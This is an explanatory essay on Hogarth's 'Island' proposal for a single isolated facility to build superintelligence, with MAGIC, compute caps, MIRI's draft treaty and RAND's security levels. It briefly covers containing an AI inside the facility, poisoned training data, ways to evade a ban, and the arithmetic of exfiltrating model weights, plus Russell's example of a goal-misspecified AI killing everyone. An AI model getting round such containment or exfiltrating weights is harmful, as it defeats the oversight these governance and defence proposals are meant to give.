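# Ian Hogarth's "Island" proposal for an isolated international facility to build superintelligence

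## What Hogarth proposed in April 2023

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, proposed the Island in "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", an essay published in the Financial Times on 13 April 2023. Under his proposal, it would be illegal to build a superintelligent AI system anywhere except in a single isolated, heavily guarded facility overseen by an intergovernmental body. Companies could not sell such a system until it was provably safe.

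Hogarth gave the idea only a few sentences in a long essay and called it a "thought experiment". Most of the details people now argue about, such as limits on computing power or rules for membership, came later from other writers.

### The author and his worry

Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and since 2018 he had co-written the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field. By April 2023 he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and held a small stake in Anthropic, one of the companies in the race he wanted to slow. In March he had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. His essay therefore argued against the interests of some companies he had invested in, but it left makers of narrower products free to continue. Two months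 later he took a government post and agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, according to the UK government's press release of 18 June 2023, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

In the essay, Hogarth recalls a machine-learning researcher telling him that "from now onwards" the world was on the brink of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a conversation retold in Al-Sibai's *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*. AGI usually means a system that performs at human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Hogarth called it "God-like AI", which he defined as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision and "can transform the world around it". *Taking control*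 (Miotti, 2023), a policy paper from the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, quotes this definition.

The new name blurred the distinction between human-level and superhuman AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines the two separately before proposing to ban both. The ambiguity is acceptable in a newspaper essay, but probably not in a law that makes one of them a crime. The definition also describes a finished system, so an inspector could not use it to check anything before or during the months when a company is building one.

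Hogarth objected largely to who was making the decisions. He wrote that it "felt deeply wrong" for "a small group of private companies without democratic oversight" to make choices that could affect every life on Earth. Miotti summarizes the next step of the argument as follows: the companies know that their systems could be very dangerous, but they cannot stop racing. Ordinary competition is enough to explain this, because a company that slows down alone hands the lead to a rival who may be less careful. Even a worried company therefore has a reason to stay ahead.

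If that is right, appeals to individual companies will not achieve much, yet the essay contains several. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), a short digest published a day after the essay, lists them as investing more in alignment research, collaborating, putting safety first, and being open to some government oversight. The digest does not mention the Island, a fair indication of how small a part it played in the essay.

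Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their makers intend. Hogarth illustrated how it could fail with an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the example, the United Nations asks an AGI to deacidify the oceans. The UN knows that badly specified goals are dangerous, so it requires the by-products to be non-toxic and harmless to fish. The system develops a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone dies slowly.

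The story is an awkward example for someone about to propose an intergovernmental laboratory. Its client is the UN, a careful public body with no shareholders, yet the result is the same disaster that a careless company would have caused. Public ownership removes one motive for haste but does not solve the alignment problem. That is a reason for the Island to have a public owner and also test systems for safety before they leave.

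Hogarth thought that far too few people were working on alignment. He wrote that in 2021 alignment researchers made up 2% of headcount at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and about 7% at OpenAI. These figures were already somewhat out of date when he published them. His own State of AI (2021) had found fewer than 100 researchers working on long-term alignment at seven leading organisations, not counting those who worked on nearer-term safety. Percentages of headcount can also mislead, since DeepMind's 2% was the largest alignment team of the seven, while Anthropic's 42% was a share of a company that had only just started. State of AI (2022) estimated that large laboratories had 300 safety researchers. That would be a threefold rise within a year if the two editions counted the same kind of work, but they may not have.

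### Two regimes

Hogarth used biology as a precedent, suggesting that God-like AI fall under rules like those for gain-of-function research, and narrow AI, which does one useful job, under rules like those for new drugs. In gain-of-function research, scientists study a virus by altering it, for instance to make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Governments regulate this work strictly and have at times halted it. Companies can develop new drugs, but must take them through clinical trials and satisfy a regulator before selling them.

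Hogarth's analogy to gain-of-function research supports only part of the Island proposal. More than one laboratory does this research, and no treaty restricts it to a single site. The Island would therefore be much stricter than the regime Hogarth chose as his model, and the extra strictness needs a separate argument.

The scheme's two regimes also leave unclear how to treat a system that is neither narrow nor God-like. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the essay, could write software, answer legal questions and hold a conversation. It was plainly not narrow, but hardly anyone would have called it God-like.

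### What the Island passage contains

Hogarth offered the Island to illustrate how the two regimes would work. Experts trying to build God-like AI would do so in a single air-gapped facility with the best security humans can build. Air-gapped means that the facility's computers have no network connection to the outside world, so data gets in or out only when somebody carries it.

The enclosure has two purposes, which the essay does not separate. One is security, which means stopping people from stealing, spying on or sabotaging the work. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without repeating the work of building it. A single theft could therefore defeat the whole arrangement. The other purpose is containment, which means stopping the AI itself from acting outside the facility. Defences that keep intruders out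 do not necessarily keep the AI in, and either kind can fail while the other still works.

Hogarth's proposal would make it illegal to try to build God-like AI anywhere outside the Island. This ban distinguishes the Island from a well-guarded laboratory. It also addresses the worry about racing, because people with no lawful rival can take their time. This works only as long as the ban holds. If the people inside come to suspect that a secret project exists, they are back in a race, this time against an opponent whose progress they cannot see.

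A God-like system could go on sale "off-island", Hogarth's term for the world outside the facility, only once it was "provably safe". He did not define "provably safe", which could mean anything from a mathematical proof to a long record of passed tests. The passage covers only commerce, so it has no rule for a member government that wanted to use an unproven system inside the facility, such as for weapons research.

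Under the last provision, an intergovernmental organisation would own the facility and would not run it for profit, as at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* therefore lists the essay among the sources of "CERN for AI", a common name for the idea of an international scientific megaproject on AI.

The name only loosely fits Hogarth's proposal. A project by that name could just as well work on clean energy or medical research, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, and it could exist alongside private laboratories, whereas Hogarth's facility would replace them in developing the most advanced AI.

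People inside the Island would build God-like AI, rather than only study its risks or wait for better science. Hogarth had signed a letter in March asking laboratories to pause temporarily, but the Island plan includes no such pause. The plan would be too permissive for someone who thinks nobody should attempt superintelligence yet, since it gathers the experts in one place and allows them to try.

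In this passage, Hogarth also names no site, member states or budget, and gives no rules on who may enter or see the results. He does not specify who would judge a system provably safe, or how anyone would find and stop a forbidden project in a country that refused to cooperate. It would be unfair to expect these details from a few sentences in a newspaper, but without them, any detailed defense or criticism of the Island has to rely on provisions supplied by someone else.

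### MAGIC

The fullest attempt at those provisions appeared six months later. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single international institution with a monopoly on advanced AI. It would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

They probably did not set out to complete Hogarth's sketch. They cite his essay once, among several calls for international bodies to govern AI, including those by UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and they never use the name "the Island". Still, the resemblance is close, and they also argue for having only one facility, which Hogarth's passage does not do.

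Some proposals of the time relied on auditors to examine a system after a company had built it. The argument against this was that an advanced system might improve rapidly during training, so an audit could come too late. Somebody would therefore have to watch the training itself and be able to abort it, which, on this argument, requires one centralised facility and a moratorium everywhere else.

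The last step is weak, because inspectors with the power to abort a training run could be stationed in several licensed laboratories. Hausenloy and colleagues partly concede this by allowing for a looser version of MAGIC, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, with some loss of security and control.

To keep MAGIC exclusive, they suggest forbidding training runs elsewhere that use more than 10^24 FLOP in total. A training run is the long calculation that produces a model's weights, and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. In *Taking control*, Miotti describes this limit as around the size of ChatGPT. A thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would reach it in just under 12 days.

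Such a limit is attractive because cloud-computing companies can check compliance using records they already keep, whereas nobody can tell in advance whether a system will turn out God-like. But the size of a training run is still a proxy for what the model can do. The authors accept that better algorithms will allow smaller runs to produce equally capable models, and they would lower the limit over time.

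MAGIC is more cautious than the Island. Its researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best available at the time, and try to develop provably safe versions. They would move slowly towards greater capability only if that worked, and would otherwise stop and wait for new evidence. Hogarth's experts would try to build God-like AI from the first day.

The secure and collective parts are closer to his outline. MAGIC would be among the most secure facilities on Earth, with its sensitive systems cut off from outside networks. An international treaty would establish it and share the benefits among its members. In *Taking control*, Miotti also has the institution maintain a "kill switch", an emergency system through which governments could halt AI development or withdraw a model already in use. The Island passage includes no such task.

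The table sets the gaps in Hogarth's passage against what the MAGIC proposal of October 2023 offers for each.

| Open question | The Island | MAGIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site | One facility, no location | A neutral and secure place, with Singapore as an example |
| Members | An intergovernmental body, no states named | Open to all states; the US and China could champion it |
| Budget | None given | No figure |
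| Access | No rules | Background checks, separate compartments for research teams, secrecy agreements backed by prison terms |
| Judge of safety | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Enforcement of the ban | Other attempts are "illegal" | Cloud companies block runs above the limit; members control exports of advanced chips |

Two of the six gaps remain after all this work: the budget and who judges safety. *Taking control* goes a little further on the second. Miotti would let development proceed once MAGIC's researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it was safe. The researchers would therefore help judge the safety of their own work, and the proposal does not settle what happens if they and the world leaders disagree.

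Hausenloy and colleagues also explicitly decline to discuss whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. They do suggest that the United States and a few other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development, could first each impose a national moratorium, and that these could then lead to a treaty.

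## Banning the work everywhere else

A guarded facility protects people only from what happens inside it. If less careful companies elsewhere are allowed to build the same systems, an accident at any one of them would do as much harm as an accident on the Island. The Island would probably also be slow. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer methods carry a "safety tax". An internet connection and more computing power make a system more capable and easier to sell, so competition favours the unsafe version. An air-gapped laboratory gives up the connection from the start. Without a ban, the Island could still do safety research for others to use, but it could not control who builds God-like AI first.

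A ban in only some countries would mostly delay superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and their paper contains a full draft treaty for doing so.

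### The hardware window of 2023

Hogarth comes closest to explaining how anyone would enforce his ban when he discusses chips, shortly after the Island passage in his essay. He wrote that the major laboratories were waiting for new hardware to arrive in 2023 so that they could train models on the scale of GPT-5. With the new chips and more money from investors, he expected models trained in 2024 to use as much as 100 times the computing power of the largest existing models. He concluded that governments had "a window through 2023" to take control by regulating access to frontier hardware.

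The deadline came from a delivery schedule, and it makes sense on those terms. Before a chip is delivered, a government can attach conditions to the sale and has only a few large buyers to deal with. After delivery, officials first have to find the chip, and the owner, who has paid for it, will object.

No government used the window in this way. American export controls limited which chips Chinese buyers could get, but not what American laboratories did with their own. A US executive order that autumn required companies only to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MAGIC's proposed threshold for a ban. A later administration rescinded the order.

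Hogarth was right about existing chips and too pessimistic about new ones. The supply chain is still narrow. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print them. A determined coalition could still control new production. But they argue that this would no longer be enough, even though new chips will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They therefore need a worldwide search for hardware that companies have already sold, and there was far less of it to find in April 2023.

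Hogarth also thought that sanctions on advanced chips made China unlikely to race ahead of DeepMind or OpenAI. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues still put China six months behind. He was right that China would not race ahead, but a lead that short offers little reassurance to anyone designing a ban. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have brought into China computing capacity equal to between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023.

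### MAGIC's scheme

The MAGIC proposal turns Hogarth's lever into a set of rules. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two thresholds for the amount of compute, measured in FLOP, used in a training run. A run that reaches the lower "Frontier Threshold" is overseen by the country where it takes place, with closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits. A run that reaches the higher "Horizon Threshold", set at 10^24 FLOP, is illegal by default. They give no number for the Frontier Threshold.

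In *Taking control*, Miotti makes the middle tier much stricter. A company in that tier would have to convince a regulator, with positive evidence, that its system kept the risk of extinction acceptably low. He also concedes that AI experts do not know how to produce such evidence. Taken literally, this requirement would start the ban at the lower threshold, which has no numerical value.

Hogarth's case for a limit of 10^24 FLOP is weak. He cites GPT-4's high marks in professional exams, AI executives' predictions that AGI was only years away, and a 1998 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the human brain's processing power in the 2020s. These are reasons to set a limit soon, but they would support 10^23 or 10^25 about as well.

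Enforcement through cloud-computing companies works better for start-ups that rent their machines than for Google and Meta, which own their data centres and would be checking themselves. Hausenloy and colleagues would also make member states responsible for verifying one another's enforcement, and cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a similar case.

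The remaining measures deal with hardware. In 2023 most commercial buyers could buy H100s, and nobody kept track of where the chips went. MAGIC's members would create a directory of advanced chips. They would also refuse to export chips, chip designs or manufacturing equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, estimates in a comment quoted by Hausenloy and colleagues that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. An inspectorate could monitor 30 organisations. The MAGIC scheme depends heavily on that number staying small, but better algorithms increase it.

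### How a limit ages

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second, but in a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data. If 40% of its capacity is used, 1,000 H100s perform 4 x 10^17 FLOP a second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 1,000 would cost around $31 million.

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues assume that it falls by a factor of 3 each year, based on historical trends that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^24 FLOP would take 27 times less after three years, or 3.7 x 10^22 FLOP. About 36 chips, together costing roughly $1.1 million, could do that in a month, and the run would be far below the legal limit.

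If r were 6, the factor would be 216, and five chips would be enough. They would fit in one standard server and cost less than many houses.

The value of 6 is only an illustration, and the value of 3 is an average that hides large jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of average progress. A regulator's limit based on the average would have been wrong as soon as the transformer was published.

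The example tracks the capability that 10^24 FLOP can produce at the start, which is not superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 x 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 x 10^24. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24, and none of them was God-like. The bigger worry is that a fixed limit would allow more capable models over time. If training efficiency tripled each year, a legal run just under 10^24 FLOP would after three years produce what once took 2.7 x 10^25, so the safety margin would shrink even if nobody broke a rule.

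MAGIC proposes lowering the limit over time. With threefold annual gains, it would have to fall to about 3.3 x 10^23 FLOP after one year, 1.1 x 10^23 after two and 3.7 x 10^22 after three. Enforcement would get harder as the limit fell. Training at the original limit takes a $31 million cluster, but after three years the rule would have to cover anyone with a million dollars, including university departments and small companies. Cloud providers would also no longer be a natural checkpoint, because the 36 chips needed would fit in a small room.

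Lowering the limit also bans more harmless work, because FLOP measure the size of a training run and not its purpose. A lower limit would eventually forbid medical and scientific models of the kind Hogarth wanted to regulate like new drugs. To set the limit, the regulator has to know how fast algorithms are improving, but the companies improving them have good reasons to keep that secret.

The facility could make the problem worse. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC's researchers might find ways to get the same capability from smaller opaque models, and warn that releasing these techniques could make the largest existing models much more powerful. They would have MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. But the Island would still be the best-equipped place in the world for discovering techniques that undermine the ban elsewhere.

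Lowering the limit probably keeps a ban workable for some years, but it will not work for decades if algorithms keep improving at anything like this rate. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' own draft goes well beyond MAGIC on enforcement. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could not measure that during training, and the same is true of Hogarth's God-like AI. So they add a presumption that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors could check those limits, at least in principle, by counting FLOP.

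The draft has separate limits for new models and for models that already exist:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Illegal |
| Any other run above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

Scher and colleagues kept the limits of 10^24 and 10^22 when they presented the proposal at a conference in 2026, although many existing models exceed the higher one. They justify this by citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

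Before a run that needs approval, the developer would hand over the code, the training data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors would be at the site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list, and the inspectors' organisation could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the same capacity in other chips, would have to keep them in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register listing the location, type and quantity of these chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

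Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would monitor the chips with cameras and power meters, and would repeat some of the declared calculations to see whether the results matched. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training a model needs much more data traffic than running a finished one (inference). If the inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

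The inspectors are human because monitoring mechanisms built into the chips can't yet be trusted. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms secure enough to resist a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. They saw no significant progress in the year after that estimate.

The rule uses 16 chips because, on optimistic assumptions about speed, a cluster of that size takes 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Few private individuals own that many. But the rule becomes less effective over time, as MAGIC's limit does. After three years of threefold annual gains, the two years would shrink to 27 days.

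Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop the gains themselves. Their draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

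Restricting research is the right response to the arithmetic, but it would also be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce. Data centres can be traced by their electricity use and fixed location, but the paper acknowledges that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. It also calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" and accepts it only because its authors see no alternative.

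A more basic gap in the inspection rules is that the United States and China, the two countries most able to cheat, could each block an inspection on their own territory. A country that suspects a secret site in another can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host must then grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. But that decision needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China.

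The draft partly makes up for this by letting each of the two main powers rely on its own intelligence services. It also allows any party to respond to a serious violation with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. The ban between the two main powers would therefore depend more on spying and threats than on inspectors. That may be realistic, but it is very different from how CERN works.

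The draft does not include an Island and would bar everyone, including the coalition itself, from building superintelligence. The coalition's technical body could authorise some training runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes it judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. The draft mentions an internationally monitored project to develop AI only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, which could last decades. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, and that an international body would not know either.

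A ban is simpler without the facility, because there is no privileged laboratory whose discoveries could leak and no large exempt cluster to worry other countries. But an Island could also help enforcement by giving the most dangerous experts lawful jobs. Scher and colleagues mention a precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. If only a few hundred people are critical to building frontier models, one facility could employ most of them. MAGIC would also bar its scientists from joining similar projects after they left.

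### Ways around a ban

Secret data centres are the obvious way to cheat, and how well they would work depends on their size. The table combines the training times and detection estimates of Scher and colleagues with the threefold annual gain. The times are shorter than in the example above because Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and chips that spend less time idle.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time for the same capability after three years | Chance of finding the site |
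| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 6 minutes | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1 hour | Intelligence agencies can probably find it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 hours | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 4 days | Starting to become quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 27 days | Likely to be challenging |

The largest sites can be detected by their buildings, heat and power lines. Clusters of 1,000 chips are the main concern, because detection is uncertain and a forbidden run takes less than two weeks. In a year, such a cluster could perform about 3 x 10^25 FLOP, six times the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B. Even the low estimate of smuggled H100s in China would be enough for a hundred such clusters.

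Scher and colleagues reply that a secret project needs people as well as chips. Workers have to install the cooling and supply the servers, and any of them might reveal the project, especially if other countries offer them asylum. Investigators could also examine sales records and visit factories that use suspicious amounts of electricity.

This would probably work against a company that was hiding chips from its own government. It would work much less well if the government was hiding them, because the government would control the sales records and the police, and detection would depend mostly on foreign intelligence and whistleblowers. The paper does not claim certainty here, and it names secret state projects as one of the main ways the agreement could fail.

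The timetable also looks optimistic. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 chips, while the appendix on tracking allows two years for the smallest clusters. Two years is more believable, but it gives owners a long time in which they could move or hide equipment.

A developer could also try distributed training, which splits one run among many small sites. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips have about the computing power of one 1,000-chip data centre, and each group on its own would be legal. The draft closes this gap on paper by counting chips, wherever they are, as a single cluster if they work on a task together or share a fast enough connection. It also caps a cluster's total memory and restricts research into better methods of distributed training.

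How much this helps depends on the technology. Today's methods need a lot of traffic between chips, so a project spread across several sites would have to use unusually fast connections or run slowly. If somebody finds a method that works well over ordinary internet connections, the project would still be illegal, but inspectors would have few ways to detect it. That is presumably why Scher and colleagues want to stop research on such methods before it succeeds.

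Open-weight models are harder to ban because anyone may already have a copy of the published weights, and a treaty cannot recall those copies. In April 2023 Hogarth complained that only private companies had access to the most powerful models in their raw form. That restriction was bad for public oversight, but it would have made a ban much easier. By mid-2025 many of the models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP were openly available.

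Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using these models and try only to prevent major improvements, through a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. This limit is a weak barrier, because 16 H100s would reach it in about ten weeks at the speeds in the table, and the draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. An owner who exceeded it would be breaking the law without anyone seeing.

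Copies of old models matter less if getting from them to God-like AI still takes a large, visible training run. They matter much more if existing models can help build better ones, because the limits on training don't apply to running a model. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that models were not obviously capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence this way. They also warned that the longer governments wait, the harder it becomes to check what a running model is doing, and that this might become impossible.

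## Protecting the facility against theft and spying

A ban on other projects would make the Island a much more attractive target. Today a government that wants a powerful model can train one, download one or pay for access. If the ban held, a government outside the agreement could get a God-like system only by stealing it.

Hogarth asked for the best security humans can build, a standard that compares the Island with other guarded buildings. The Island would need to stop the best-equipped intelligence agencies in the world, and in 2023 even the best security almost certainly could not have done that.

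### MAGIC's precautions

Hausenloy and colleagues describe most of MAGIC's security in one paragraph. The physical measures are biometric entry controls, video surveillance, patrols and an isolated building. The digital measures are an air gap around sensitive systems and specialised encrypted hardware. In *Taking control*, Miotti adds security clearances, regular vulnerability testing and strict rules on access.

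Most of the other security measures concern staff. Scientists would go through background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", which in the nuclear industry means looking into people's finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. They would work in separate compartments so that no single spy could see everything.

MAGIC's prison terms for leaks and its non-compete clauses for former staff depend on national courts, because an international organisation has no prisons. A scientist who had spied for his own government could go home, where only that government could prosecute him.

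Hausenloy and colleagues also cite CERN and say its scientists need clearances for classified work. This is an odd example, since CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the organisation to publish its results. Hogarth wanted the Island to be owned in the same way as CERN, but it could not have been as open.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, provides a way to measure this protection. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers each level should stop.

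| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, antivirus software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | Background checks, few people with access to the weights |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, a security team of about 100 |
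| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, armed guards |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND also asks for independent layers of defence (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

Life at SL5 would be slow and unpleasant. Nobody could work on the system alone. Staff would regularly, perhaps every week, inspect every device on the isolated network for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. If they lost an encryption key, they would lose the data it protected for good. They could not plug in an outside device even to fix a breakdown. Senior officials and people who handled sensitive material would have bodyguards.

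MAGIC's precautions are uneven on this scale. The air gap is an SL5 measure, but cameras and patrols appear at SL2 and background checks at SL3. The MAGIC paper does not discuss who supplies the facility's equipment, how to block the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, or how to limit outgoing data. These gaps matter because attackers can choose their method, and RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another.

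RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the necessary hardware did not exist, and a private company would probably need help from national security agencies. Some of the experts thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

The Island would have an advantage over a company because it would not have to keep its models online for customers. It could keep everything on a completely isolated network, which RAND recommends for training and for research that needs direct access to the weights. RAND also wants sealed, tamper-proof devices that can run a model but cannot output its weights. It knew of no existing example, but such devices are mostly for serving customers.

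That advantage would end with the first sale to a customer off the island, who would need either a copy of the model in another data centre or a connection to the facility. Theft would matter even if the model had passed the safety test because, as Hausenloy and colleagues point out, malicious people can misuse a system designed with safety measures.

### Progress since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, is trying to make the top level achievable. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the people involved include decision-makers from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and chip providers.

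A first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), followed a year later. It plans for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. The standard is voluntary and aims to give laboratories the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to do so.

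The design air-gaps the whole research network, so no part of it connects to the internet. Inside the network, the machines that work directly with the weights are kept in "weight enclaves". Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody can write code there interactively. Researchers try out new ideas on the rest of the network. The rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings with radio shielding, and people enter through two interlocking doors.

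This is much closer to a building plan than anything in the MAGIC paper, but three problems remain unsolved. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough, and they find that current AI chips lack some necessary protections. Finally, an air-gapped laboratory still needs to bring in training data, and an attacker could hide material in that data to corrupt the model. They consider the best available screening insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

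Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, so SL5 could be ready at about the same time as the systems it is supposed to protect, or later. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort in the United States to reach SL5.

The laboratories have taken smaller steps. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights, as part of its ASL-3 protections. Those protections covered criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not states that specifically targeted the company. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the Task Force's draft, though according to the acknowledgements this does not imply endorsement.

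### Limiting outgoing data

Weights are large files, so a slow connection out of the facility would give guards more time to notice a theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 x 10^12 bits. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief could copy it out in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

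A physical limit on the data rate, such as a low-capacity cable, keeps working after a hacker has taken over the software. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want one at the edge of each weight enclave.

However, a thief may need much less data than the original file contains. RAND points out that models still perform fairly well when each parameter is stored in 4 bits, which would halve the size of the terabyte model. In a mixture-of-experts model, where different parts handle different inputs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore suggests assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size. The table applies several limits to the terabyte model.

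| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (1,000 GB) | 4-bit copy (500 GB) | A tenth of the size (100 GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 50 GB a month (RAND's SL5 ceiling) | 20 months | 10 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the weights a year (RAND's SL4 example) | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 400 KB an hour (RAND's SL3 example) | 285 years | 143 years | 29 years |

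The limits are higher at higher security levels, but they cover different things. The SL3 limit is for a single server, and the SL4 limit is for all continuous network connections. The SL5 limit also includes disks and documents that people carry out, and several people have to approve each removal. At 50 GB a month, two months of careless approvals could be enough to lose a usable model, so the protection comes mainly from those reviewers.

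A strict limit would be tolerable for research. Five per cent of a terabyte a year is about 1,600 characters, or roughly 260 words, a second. That would be enough for around 60 people to read the model's answers continuously, but far too little for a product with millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits were useful, and some expected them to severely disrupt legitimate work.

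The guards would also have to search people, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. At SL5, RAND would allow only storage devices that hold less than a hundredth of the full weights, such as optical discs, so a thief would have to smuggle out more than 100 of them to take the full weights.

None of this protects ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers techniques that improve AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation or learn by glancing at a screen. It describes these insights as far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. This is particularly bad for the Island, because a leaked training technique could undermine the ban elsewhere even if the weights stayed safe.

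### The Manhattan Project

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that information can be kept secret, given enough motivation and resources. Their evidence is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. They write that the US military kept the project's nature secret from 1942 to 1946, although the project employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

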